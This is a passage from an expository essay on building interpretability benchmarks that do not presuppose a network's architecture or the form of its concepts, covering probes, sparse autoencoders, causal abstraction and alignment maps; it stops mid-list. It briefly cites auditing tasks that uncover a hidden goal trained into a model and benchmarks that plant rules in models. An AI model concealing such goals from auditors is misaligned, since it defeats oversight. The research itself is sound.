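# Designing Benchmarks for Interpretability Tools Without Assuming the Network's Architecture or the Form of Its Concepts

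## What an interpretability benchmark tests and what it can take for granted

An interpretability benchmark is a standard test for interpretability tools, the methods that take a trained neural network and return a claim about what it represents or how it computes. The benchmark supplies one or more networks, a question about them and a rule for scoring the answers. Such tests are unusually hard to build because nobody knows the correct answer for most networks. The designer has to assume something about how networks work to write an answer key, and that assumption can favour some tools over others. No standard work explains how to build a benchmark without such assumptions. The available guidance comes from related research on the causal analysis of networks, on networks with mechanisms that researchers built in, and on how existing scores have misled people.

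### What the tools read and what they return

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as a sentence, is converted into numbers that pass through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives, then passes the result on. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. When a pattern in the activations carries a piece of information, such as that a sentence is in French, that pattern is the network's representation of the information.

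A network's architecture is the fixed layout of its layers and connections. Most language models have the transformer architecture, in which components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Before training, an initialisation scheme sets the weights, normally by drawing random numbers. Training then changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to improve the outputs on a batch of examples. Engineers choose the architecture, initialisation scheme and training procedure, but not the mechanism the network learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People might add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood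 this method only in retrospect.

One way to study such a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from activations. The user picks the concept, gathers labelled examples, records the activations at some layer and fits a classifier, usually a linear one. This gives an accuracy and, for a linear probe, a direction in activation space associated with the concept. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

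A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of tests for these tools, an encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of strengths, h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original, x̂ = W₂h + b₂. Training minimises

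‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the squared term penalises errors of reconstruction, the other term penalises having many directions active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The user ends up with a catalogue of thousands of directions, none of which yet has a name.

Circuit discovery identifies a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections said to carry out a task. Researchers usually do this by replacing a component's activations with those from another prompt. For example, they run a language model on "the capital of France is", replace one component's activations with those the model produced for "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Components that shift the answer go into the circuit.

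Attribution maps score each pixel or word of the input for its influence on the output, but don't describe what happens in between. Finally, written descriptions make claims about the network in ordinary language. A language model may read the texts that activate a component most strongly and propose a label for it, or a specially trained model may answer questions about a set of activations directly.

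Interpretability tools are hard to compare because their outputs can be as different as an accuracy score, a catalogue of directions, a wiring diagram, a heat map and a sentence. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity and circuits by how much of the behaviour they recover, even when both are used to steer a model's output. Even two circuits may not be comparable, since one method may work with whole attention modules and another with single neurons.

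### Why the answer key is usually missing

We can't list the concepts a language model has learned by looking at it, the way we can confirm that a photograph shows a dog. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) starts its audit of sparse autoencoder tests from this problem. Because a language model's "true features" are unknown, the field has no ground truth, or known correct answer, to compare results against and relies on indirect scores instead.

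The plausibility of an interpretation is weak evidence that it is correct. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people read the texts that most strongly activated a given direction and wrote down what it seemed to mean. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which data set the texts came from. Successful interventions can also mislead. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions of causal claims, describes a case in which changing the activations along an apparently correct direction altered the model's behaviour as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect, so the result could not identify either as the correct one.

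There may also be more than one right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives two causes. The observations may be too thin to choose between rival explanations (underspecification), or the network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour (overdetermination). In an overdetermined network, a researcher can remove one component and see no change because another compensates. More data of the same kind will not help in this case; the researcher needs more targeted interventions. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

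### Four presuppositions

Here, a presupposition is an assumption in a benchmark's design that favours some tools regardless of what the networks contain. The literature has no agreed list of presuppositions, but four kinds recur often enough to treat separately. This grouping is an inference from the cases below.

The plainest assumption is about architecture. If the answer key is a list of attention heads, a tool that reports a pattern spread across several heads or layers cannot match it, even though Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers do spread representations this way. The key also doesn't apply to Mamba or RWKV, which replace standard attention with an internal state updated at each step. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all current techniques were developed around transformers. Researchers have since adapted a few of them to Mamba and RWKV, with varying success,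 so a designer does not have to restrict a test to attention heads.

Starting weights and the training recipe are easier to overlook. If a benchmark contains only one network, trained from one random initialisation, developers can tune their tools to quirks of that initialisation without anyone noticing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a change of random initialisation among the small alterations that can radically change an explanation. Some designers use a training recipe that makes the network keep a particular quantity in a particular place, so that they know the answer in advance. This plausibly favours tools that look for tidy, localised quantities, which ordinary training may not produce.

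A benchmark can also assume that concepts take a particular form in the network. It might count an answer as correct only if the tool names a single neuron, but individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Accepting one fixed direction per concept instead is less restrictive, but it still assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this hypothesis, in which some concepts take this form, from a strong version, in which all do. The success of linear probes supports the weak version, while counterexamples have refuted the strong one for some models. If a network stores a concept in another form, a benchmark that accepts only directions will mark the right answer wrong. The choice of which concepts to test is also an assumption. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a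 natural human description, so a test built from concepts people can name will miss those they can't.

The remaining assumption is that a tool's own measure of success is the right one. SAEs are trained for both reconstruction and sparsity, so a benchmark that ranks tools by sparsity gives them credit for what their training already forced them to do. Karvonen and colleagues point to an extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active direction per input could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. In a milder case that occurs in practice, a direction that seems to stand for "starts with S" may fire on 95 per cent of such words and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent, because a more specific direction fires on those instead, which improves the sparsity score. When Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs on a broader set of measures, a nested design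 called Matryoshka did slightly worse than its rivals on sparsity and reconstruction but substantially better at separating independent concepts, so a benchmark using only the first two measures would have rejected it.

### Declaring what cannot be removed

No benchmark can be completely neutral, because every network has some architecture and every score measures only some things. A designer can make a benchmark more neutral by dropping an assumption, or by varying it across several architectures and several random draws. The designer can state any remaining assumptions in the benchmark's description.

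*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) openly builds linear representation into its test data. It tests SAEs on artificial activations generated as a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, where each dᵢ is a known direction that stands for one feature, cᵢ is that feature's strength (usually zero), and b is a constant offset. The standard version has 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and others can occur only when a broader feature does. The paper treats the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that cannot recover the features in the setting it was designed for is unlikely to succeed on a real language model.

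That argument applies only to low scores. A high score does not show that an SAE will work where concepts take other forms, and the benchmark cannot show the value of a tool designed for those forms. It can therefore rank SAEs against each other but cannot settle whether SAEs are the right tool. Even the inference from a low score assumes that the artificial data are not harder than real activations in some irrelevant way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer some support for this assumption, since several patterns familiar from SAEs on real language models reappear in their data.

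A benchmark should state the three ingredients to which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces any interpretability task: the questions that an explanation must answer, the set of admissible explanations, and the measure of error. Most presuppositions concern one of these. Lin and Liu ask for more from anyone who makes a causal claim, including a test of at least one core assumption and a statement of how the conclusion would change if it failed. Their evidence that researchers neglect this is suggestive but limited. None of the ten papers they selected by hand had a section on such assumptions, and five treated a good score as causal support without saying what would justify that. They also report a check of 30 papers, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so their failure to find such a section proves little.

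### Can a leaderboard do the work?

Barez and colleagues list the bad habits that are common when each paper devises its own test: hand-picked examples, missing comparisons with simpler methods, and explanations that persuade more than they inform. A shared benchmark with fixed networks and scoring makes all of these harder. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues for concrete tasks, such as uncovering the hidden goal of a specially trained model, because they provide feedback that "stops you fooling yourself".

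Sceptics reply that a benchmark's ranking of tools is only as good as its answer key. In image recognition, a researcher can try ideas quickly, keep whatever raises the score and still end up with something useful, because the labels are mostly right. Reliable answers are harder to get in interpretability, since nobody is sure what a naturally trained network has learned, and a network forced to learn a known algorithm may not resemble the networks people care about. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition proposal, raises the second problem with several existing benchmarks, arguing that their highly controlled settings limit what they can reveal about the most advanced models. It proposes testing whether tools can tell stable reasoning from brittle strategies that fail when a problem changes. This test is closer to practical use, though a tool might pass it without identifying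 any mechanism.

The scores can also be faulty. Chanin's audit found that two SAEBench measures declined during training at some settings, as if training made the SAE worse. On a set of closely related SAEs, only seven of 34 measures separated the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven simply measured reconstruction. Picking a winner from a single run of the other 27 would mostly reflect chance.

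A score therefore cannot replace the usual scientific checks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that the further a conclusion goes beyond the test items, the more conditions have to hold, and researchers owe evidence for each. Going from "this tool scored higher on these networks" to "this tool finds mechanisms" requires much more evidence than going to a claim about similar networks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks whether a claim can be proved false, whether others can reproduce it and whether it predicts anything new. It judges that none of four common families of methods, including SAEs and probes, yet meets all three standards. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) would add guidelines that the field keeps revising through collaborative review. One of its example goals is to express every claim as nodes, edges, interventions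 and numerical results, so that software can recompute the scores. This would make results easier to compare, but the format suits circuits far better than written descriptions, so it again presupposes what form the answer takes.

Known-answer tests are still useful. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that trains simple decision rules into language models and tests whether tools help to recover them, accepts that its setting is less realistic, but argues that a method that struggles in a favourable, simplified setting is unlikely to cope with a harder one. Known answers also help to expose bad scores. In his audit, Chanin needed artificial data with known features to establish that one of the faulty measures moved in the opposite direction from the truth at some settings. Known-answer tests are therefore much more reliable for rejecting bad tools and scores than for certifying good ones.

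### The order of decisions

A designer who wants to control a benchmark's presuppositions does best to make decisions in an order where each one constrains the next. The first decision is the target, because finding a concept and finding a mechanism require different answer keys. The second is the range of admissible answers, especially how much freedom a tool has in translating activations into the terms of its claim. The designer can choose a source of ground truth only after settling these two, either by building a network around a known mechanism or by planting a concept or behaviour through training. Next, the designer chooses the architectures, initialisation schemes and training runs, which determine how far a result extends beyond a single network. Scores come after that, first for features and circuits and then for predictions and discoveries that tools of any kind can make. The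 last decision is which controls to include, above all null networks, which lack the mechanism in question and on which a sound tool should report finding nothing.

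## Stating what the tool must find

The target of a benchmark is what a correct answer must describe. The task "Find the attention head that compares the first two items" gives away part of the answer by implying that a single head does the comparing. "Find how the network works out whether the first two items match" doesn't specify where or in what form the network does this, so it applies to a transformer and to a network with no attention heads. To keep the target this general, a designer can define it as a step in an algorithm, the function from inputs to outputs, or a structure in the training data.

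### Questions, explanations and error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error into one formula. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, which should give the same answers as the network. A typical question is what the network would output if someone forced one activation to a certain value. A distribution μ settles how much each question counts, and D measures how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The error of an explanation e is

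L(e) = the average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(q(C), Sₑ(q))

where C is the network together with the inputs of interest, q(C) is the true answer and Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation gives. The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest error. Familiar methods already make all these choices, usually without saying so.

| Method | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
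|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear or other small classifiers | Classification loss |
| Circuit discovery | What is the output when everything outside the circuit is switched off? | Subgraphs of the network | Distance between output distributions |
| Causal abstraction | What is the output after a swap of activations between two inputs? | Alignments between an algorithm's variables and parts of the activations | Share of wrong predictions |

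The measure of error is the easiest part to specify without mentioning an architecture, because the share of wrong predictions means the same thing for any network. Questions are neutral as long as they mention only inputs, outputs and the steps of an algorithm. For example, a benchmark can ask what the output would be if the comparison of the first two items had come out the other way, but not what happens if we switch off head 9, since some networks have no attention heads.

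The admissible explanations are harder to specify. A subgraph only makes sense relative to a particular list of parts, and a linear probe works on any architecture but assumes that the concept is represented linearly. A designer could avoid such assumptions by accepting anything that can answer the questions and scoring only the answers, though this is an inference from the framework. If the designer does restrict the set, a high error from even the best admissible explanation shows that the set was too narrow for that network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests settling arguments about linear representation by measuring how well the best linear explanation does. The paper concedes that a designer can still choose a task on which a favourite explanation scores best, and asks only that the choice be public.

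A benchmark's questions also have to match the claim it is meant to support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher may ask whether certain activations predict refusal, whether changing them produces refusal, or which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it wrongly complied with. Evidence that answers one of these questions doesn't answer the ones after it. A benchmark that tests only prediction therefore can't show that a tool finds the causes of refusal, however many prompts it contains.

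### A step in an algorithm

Causal abstraction lets a designer name a step in an algorithm and test whether a network carries it out, without deciding beforehand where in the network that happens. It treats the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the example of assembly code, which describes what a computer's hardware does but leaves out most of the detail.

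To compare two such models, a researcher needs an alignment. As Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) define it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, an alignment gives each variable of the algorithm a set of network variables and a function τ, the alignment map, that translates their values. The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N under that alignment if, for every input x and every intervention that sets some internal variables I to values i,

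τ(N with I ← i, run on x) = A with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x)

Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same outcome as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm.

Nobody can try every intervention on a real network, so researchers sample interchange interventions, the same kind of swap that circuit discovery uses. In each one, they run the network on a "base" input and replace the activations that supposedly carry a variable with those from a "source" input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

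The standard example is a task in which the network receives four items and must output whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The output is true if both pairs match or if neither does. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), each item is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, but single digits are enough to show the logic. The hypothesised algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then checks whether the two results agree.

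| Input | Items | Left equality | Right equality | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 3, 5, 8 | true | false | false |
| Source | 2, 7, 4, 4 | false | true | false |
| Base with the source's left equality | | false | false | true |

Neither input produces "true" by itself. If pasting in the activations that a tool picked out changes the output to "true", the network has combined the source's left equality with the base's right equality, as the algorithm would. If the output stays "false", the tool's claim fails on this pair. The target is "whether x₁ equals x₂", and the test works the same way whether the network stores that information in one neuron or across hundreds.

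The choice of pairs affects what the score means. Suppose the truth values of the equalities are independent and balanced across the inputs. A tool that points at activations the network never uses will score 50 per cent, because half of the sources have the same left equality as the base, and for those the swap should change nothing. A tool that points at the entire hidden layer also scores 50 per cent, because the swap then copies the right equality too, and this matches the base's right equality half the time. A designer should report these baselines, along with results on random networks, or leave out the pairs on which a useless tool succeeds.

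Geiger and colleagues trained a simple feed-forward network that solved the equality task perfectly. Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for a rotation of the activations that gives each variable its own dimensions. They used a rotation because earlier methods assumed that each variable had its own separate group of neurons, which can make a correct hypothesis look false. The method found an alignment with an IIA of 100 per cent.

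They show this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Take "false, true" as the base and "true, true" as the source. Importing the source's p should make the output true. But replacing the base's first neuron value with the source's gives a sum of about 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false and the hypothesis appears to fail. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees separates p from q, and every swap then works. The network does implement the algorithm, and the first swap failed because of the choice of axes. Deciding how much more freedom than a rotation a benchmark should allow is a separate problem, since even random networks can appear to implement an algorithm when the alignment map is unrestricted.

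Perfect IIA can also leave the target ambiguous. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. They found a perfect alignment between part of the model's activations and a variable for the relation between the words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal". But that part broke down into a representation of each word, with no separate record of the relation. The equality network passed the same check, because its record of whether two items matched did not break down into records of the items. If a benchmark's target is a relation, its questions need to distinguish the relation from the information needed to compute it.

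### The function from inputs to outputs

A designer can avoid specifying anything about network internals by asking a tool to help predict the network's outputs on new inputs. This target needs no alignment and no theory of how networks store concepts, and it has a definite answer that anyone can find by running the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about ordinary performance benchmarks, describing a model's performance on a given distribution of inputs as a well-posed question.

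Very different mechanisms can compute the same function. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of the numbers from 1 to 10. One solution sorts the list and checks the result. Another uses counting to detect duplicates, since ten numbers with no repeats must include all ten values. Sun and Toneva built transformers of both kinds, all at least 96 per cent accurate. A tool that described a sorting network as a counting one would therefore get nearly full marks on a test of predictions alone.

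If a tool is meant to warn users about inputs on which the network fails, a correct description of the function the network computes is enough. But a function learned from one range of inputs is weak evidence of what the network does on unfamiliar inputs, where two mechanisms that previously gave the same outputs may give different ones. It also doesn't help someone who wants to edit the network. A benchmark for tools meant to predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs or guide edits needs internal targets, or at least test inputs on which the rival mechanisms give different outputs.

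### A structure in the data

A benchmark can also avoid depending on one architecture by taking the answer from the world the network learned about. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *The Pragmascope Idea*, is that distant parts of the world affect each other only through fairly small summaries, that a broad class of learning systems converges on subsets of these summaries, and that the summaries match the things and concepts people recognise. An object's temperature is an everyday example of such a summary, since it lets us predict which way heat will flow without tracking individual molecules.

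Wentworth proposes an instrument that would take in a trained network, perhaps with its training data, and return the summaries the network has learned. If the hypothesis holds, networks with different architectures but the same training data should produce overlapping results. A network should also predict well on tasks that involve concepts the instrument finds in it, and badly on tasks that involve concepts the instrument finds to be missing. These checks would be useful in a benchmark because they don't refer to layers, heads or neurons.

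Wentworth presented the convergence of learning systems as an open question, and he did not yet know what data structure the instrument should return. A commenter raised the more basic problem that a network that has absorbed all the regularities in its data is not guaranteed to hold them in a form anyone can conveniently extract. Wentworth replied that some mathematical arguments point to a fairly simple form, but agreed that nobody had worked out how to connect the variables in those arguments to the parts of a network.

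Wentworth's early experiments give the idea only weak support. He had predicted that the directions in which the data most tightly constrained one network's weights would carry over to a second network with a different architecture. When he tested this on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, a few misclassified or barely correct examples dominated the results, and the predicted effect mattered little. An experiment on networks that generate images went better. When two networks produced roughly the same image, largely the same changes to the image were locally possible in both. Wentworth described this work as rough heuristic testing, and it provided little evidence about the networks' internals.

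Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation gives a more exact account of when the data determine the concepts. It concerns latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that help explain observations. Abram Demski's *Condensation and relevance* contrasts condensation with ordinary compression, which shortens a description but mixes all the information together. Condensation also sorts the information into separate pieces, so that answering a typical question requires only a few of them.

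Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation*, explain how the theory scores a description. Choose any set A of observations and find every latent variable that contributes to at least one of them. Then add up their information content:

score(A) = Σ H(Yⱼ | parents of Yⱼ) ≥ H(A)

Here H is entropy, the average amount of information in a variable, and the parents of Yⱼ are the more general variables it depends on. The score is always at least H(A), the information in the observations. A good description comes close to this minimum for every choice of A at once.

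Gillen and Chiang's example is a set of 36 points from four clusters in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones gets a perfect score on the whole set but very bad scores on most smaller subsets, because describing a single point can require information about many others. A model with variables for the group centres, the cluster centres and the clusters' shared shape does much better on most subsets. Two descriptions with perfect scores on every subset must agree on the data's concepts, in the sense that each concept in one is a function of the corresponding concept in the other. This holds provided that a "concept" includes the more general variables above it.

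Perfect scores require every latent variable to be recoverable from any single observation that it affects, which is a strong requirement. For example, a single point gives only a rough idea of its cluster's centre. Eisenstat has since proposed looser conditions in *Research directions in condensation*. When the latent variables affect sufficiently different sets of observations, two good descriptions should still match one to one. Without that separation, each variable in one description is determined by some small group of variables in the other.

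Eisenstat acknowledges that few realistic cases satisfy these conditions. His main worked example uses biased dice, and he wants less artificial examples. In a picture of a tree, one variable might give the tree's overall position and others the shape of its branches. The theorem cannot cleanly separate these variables without a clear gap in scale between tree and branch. In a random walk, equally reasonable descriptions can divide time at different points, so their variables do not match one to one.

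Both proposals suggest that a benchmark designer could generate training data from known latent variables and use those variables as the answer key. This key would not depend on the network's architecture. However, it would describe only the data, and a network may perform well without learning every variable used to generate them. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts only that networks learn subsets of the summaries. Before marking a tool wrong for missing a variable, the designer would therefore need separate evidence, from the network's behaviour or from interventions, that the network had learned it.

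### Is there one right answer?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check vast numbers of explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first searched for circuits that could compute XOR by themselves, then for ways of reading the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms had alignments with an IIA of 100 per cent, 159 in total after the researchers discarded redundant ones.

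As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

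Some of this abundance comes from weak tests. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, and a circuit passed if it gave the right outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how testing more interventions can help. In its example, a network copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs "A or B". If the test only switches off whatever lies outside the proposed circuit, then A alone, B alone and both together all pass. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair, which is the full mechanism, and cannot choose between the other two. Suppose the test also sets A to 1 while X is 0. The real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 rules out A alone in the same way, so only the pair passes.

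When at least one admissible explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. This is a good reason to include many kinds of intervention in a benchmark, but doing so doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will remain. The 159 alignments in the XOR network all passed every interchange intervention for their algorithm. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

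Whether this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may accept rival explanations of this kind, but someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually runs needs evidence that singles it out. Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks, and larger ones may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

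Published work rarely addresses the issue. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which evidence supports one causal explanation over its rivals. The papers also lacked a full test that could have refuted their causal claims, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Only two clearly separated a good score from evidence for a unique mechanism, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods. One person coded all the papers, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

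Lin and Liu's examples show why a benchmark's description should state such assumptions. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders often assume that a network has one true set of features. A later comparison of autoencoders of different sizes found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. A benchmark that used either autoencoder's features as its answer key would penalise the other for differences that may have nothing to do with the network.

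### Scoring against a class of answers

If several explanations are equally good, a fair benchmark has to accept all of them and still reject the bad ones. Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the available interactions. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The class therefore depends on which tests are permitted, so a designer who allows only observation will have to accept more answers than one who allows interventions.

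The designer must also decide which differences between a tool's answer and the expected one matter. In the equality task, a tool that reports "x₁ differs from x₂" has found the same variable as one that reports "x₁ equals x₂", with the labels reversed, so both should get full marks. Other cases depend on the purpose. Sorting a list upwards and sorting it downwards are different procedures, but a user may care only that the network is sorting rather than counting. The benchmark should state these rules before anyone runs a tool, because a designer who sets them afterwards can excuse almost any answer.

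Even a tiny network can have hundreds of thousands of acceptable explanations, so listing them all is impractical. Testing each submission on a common set of questions is easier, and the designer can accept any that answers them as well as the reference explanation does. The questions need to include cases on which plausible wrong explanations fail, which the designer can check by submitting some wrong ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that tools report the whole class of candidate explanations when the evidence can't narrow it down. Such reports would need two scores, one for whether the class contains a correct explanation and one for how much it rules out, because otherwise a tool could win by returning every possible explanation.

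Comparing explanations across networks is harder, because two networks may have no parts in common. Sun and Toneva propose a test of interpretive equivalence, meaning whether two networks share an interpretation, that does not require anyone to say what the interpretation is. They make variants of each network by altering components that do not contribute to the task, which should leave its mechanism intact. They then compare the networks' internal representations by measuring how well a linear transformation can turn one into the other. If a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network, the two probably work in the same way. The resulting score, called congruity, is

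congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s counts how often a network was at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. Each round makes two comparisons, one for each network. If the variants win half the time, s equals n and congruity is 1. If they always win, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

On the permutation task, Sun and Toneva hand-coded six solutions and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the four kinds of sorting network and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so it reflected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches. They also tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on identifying which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Earlier research had found that the families use different circuits for this. Congruity averaged 0.73 and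 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

A benchmark could use this method to check whether a new network uses the same algorithm as a reference network whose mechanism is known, and so whether the same answer key applies to both. In the language-model tests, however, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits from earlier studies to decide which components they could safely alter, so someone had already done part of the interpretive work. The comparison is also linear, and they acknowledge that it may poorly describe representations with a more complicated geometry. The method could then fail to match two networks that share an algorithm but store its variables in differently curved forms, and the benchmark would wrongly give them separate answer keys.

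## Deciding how freely a tool may read the network

A benchmark's designer has to decide which alignment maps a tool may use. Allowing only single neurons or directions excludes concepts stored in other forms, but allowing every map lets a tool find almost any algorithm in almost any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to balance these two risks. The designer therefore has to pick a limit, test which false findings it still allows, and publish the limit with the results.

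### Three hypotheses about storage

An invertible function φ does most of the translating. It rewrites a layer's activations h as an equally long list of new coordinates, and the tool assigns some of these coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. To carry out an interchange intervention, the tool copies a variable's coordinates from the source input to the base input, then converts the result back into activations:

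h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h of the base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h of the source))

The network continues its calculation from h′, and the result counts towards interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as before. The choice of φ reflects a hypothesis about how networks store information.

| Hypothesis | Where a variable's information lies | Alignment map |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged basis | In its own group of neurons | Identity: φ(h) = h |
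| Linear representation | In directions or flat subspaces of the activation space | Orthogonal matrix: φ(h) = Wh |
| Non-linear representation | In any form, including curved ones | Reversible neural network |

With the identity map, the tool can only choose which neurons to swap. An orthogonal matrix allows the rotations that distributed alignment search uses, as well as reflections, but no stretching. A reversible network can also bend the space. It splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and computes

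a′ = a + F(b) and b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting the same quantities in reverse order recovers a and b, so the map stays invertible however complicated F and G are. Adding layers or making them wider gives the tool more freedom.

There are reasons to expect networks to store concepts linearly, as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that networks do much of their work by multiplying and adding, which makes directions easy to use. Many networks also rescale their activations at each layer, which preserves direction but may change length. Neither reason shows that networks store every concept this way.

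### Evidence of other forms

Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, provide a clear counterexample. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained such networks to repeat sequences. The networks encoded each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's magnitude. If a symbol appeared twice, the vectors for both occurrences lay along the same line, so no rotation could give each position its own subspace.

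Researchers studying a transformer trained on the board game Othello first concluded that it represented the board non-linearly. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes reached 99 per cent accuracy in the middle of the network once they had to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone". The network stored the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it was. A linear test can therefore fail because the benchmark tests for the wrong concept.

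Researchers also disagree about what counts as linear. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists this as non-linear storage, while Geiger, Harding and Icard call such features linear but multi-dimensional. A rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, but a benchmark would accept this correct answer only if it let tools report two-dimensional features as well as single directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A benchmark that assumes linearity therefore needs to specify which version it assumes.

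When a network stores a quantity along a curve, the curve's shape also affects interventions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested this in a language model that was predicting numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Pushing the activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700 made the predictions much too spread out by the time they centred on 500. Moving the activations along their natural curve shifted the mean and roughly preserved the spread. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in language models on reasoning tasks and in a model that generates video.

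*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. The curved representations weaken the case for straight directions more than the case for flat subspaces, since a subspace with enough dimensions can contain a curve. Limiting the tool to linear reads is therefore a reasonable starting point for language models, but it will sometimes exclude the correct answer.

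### Why unlimited freedom makes the test empty

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
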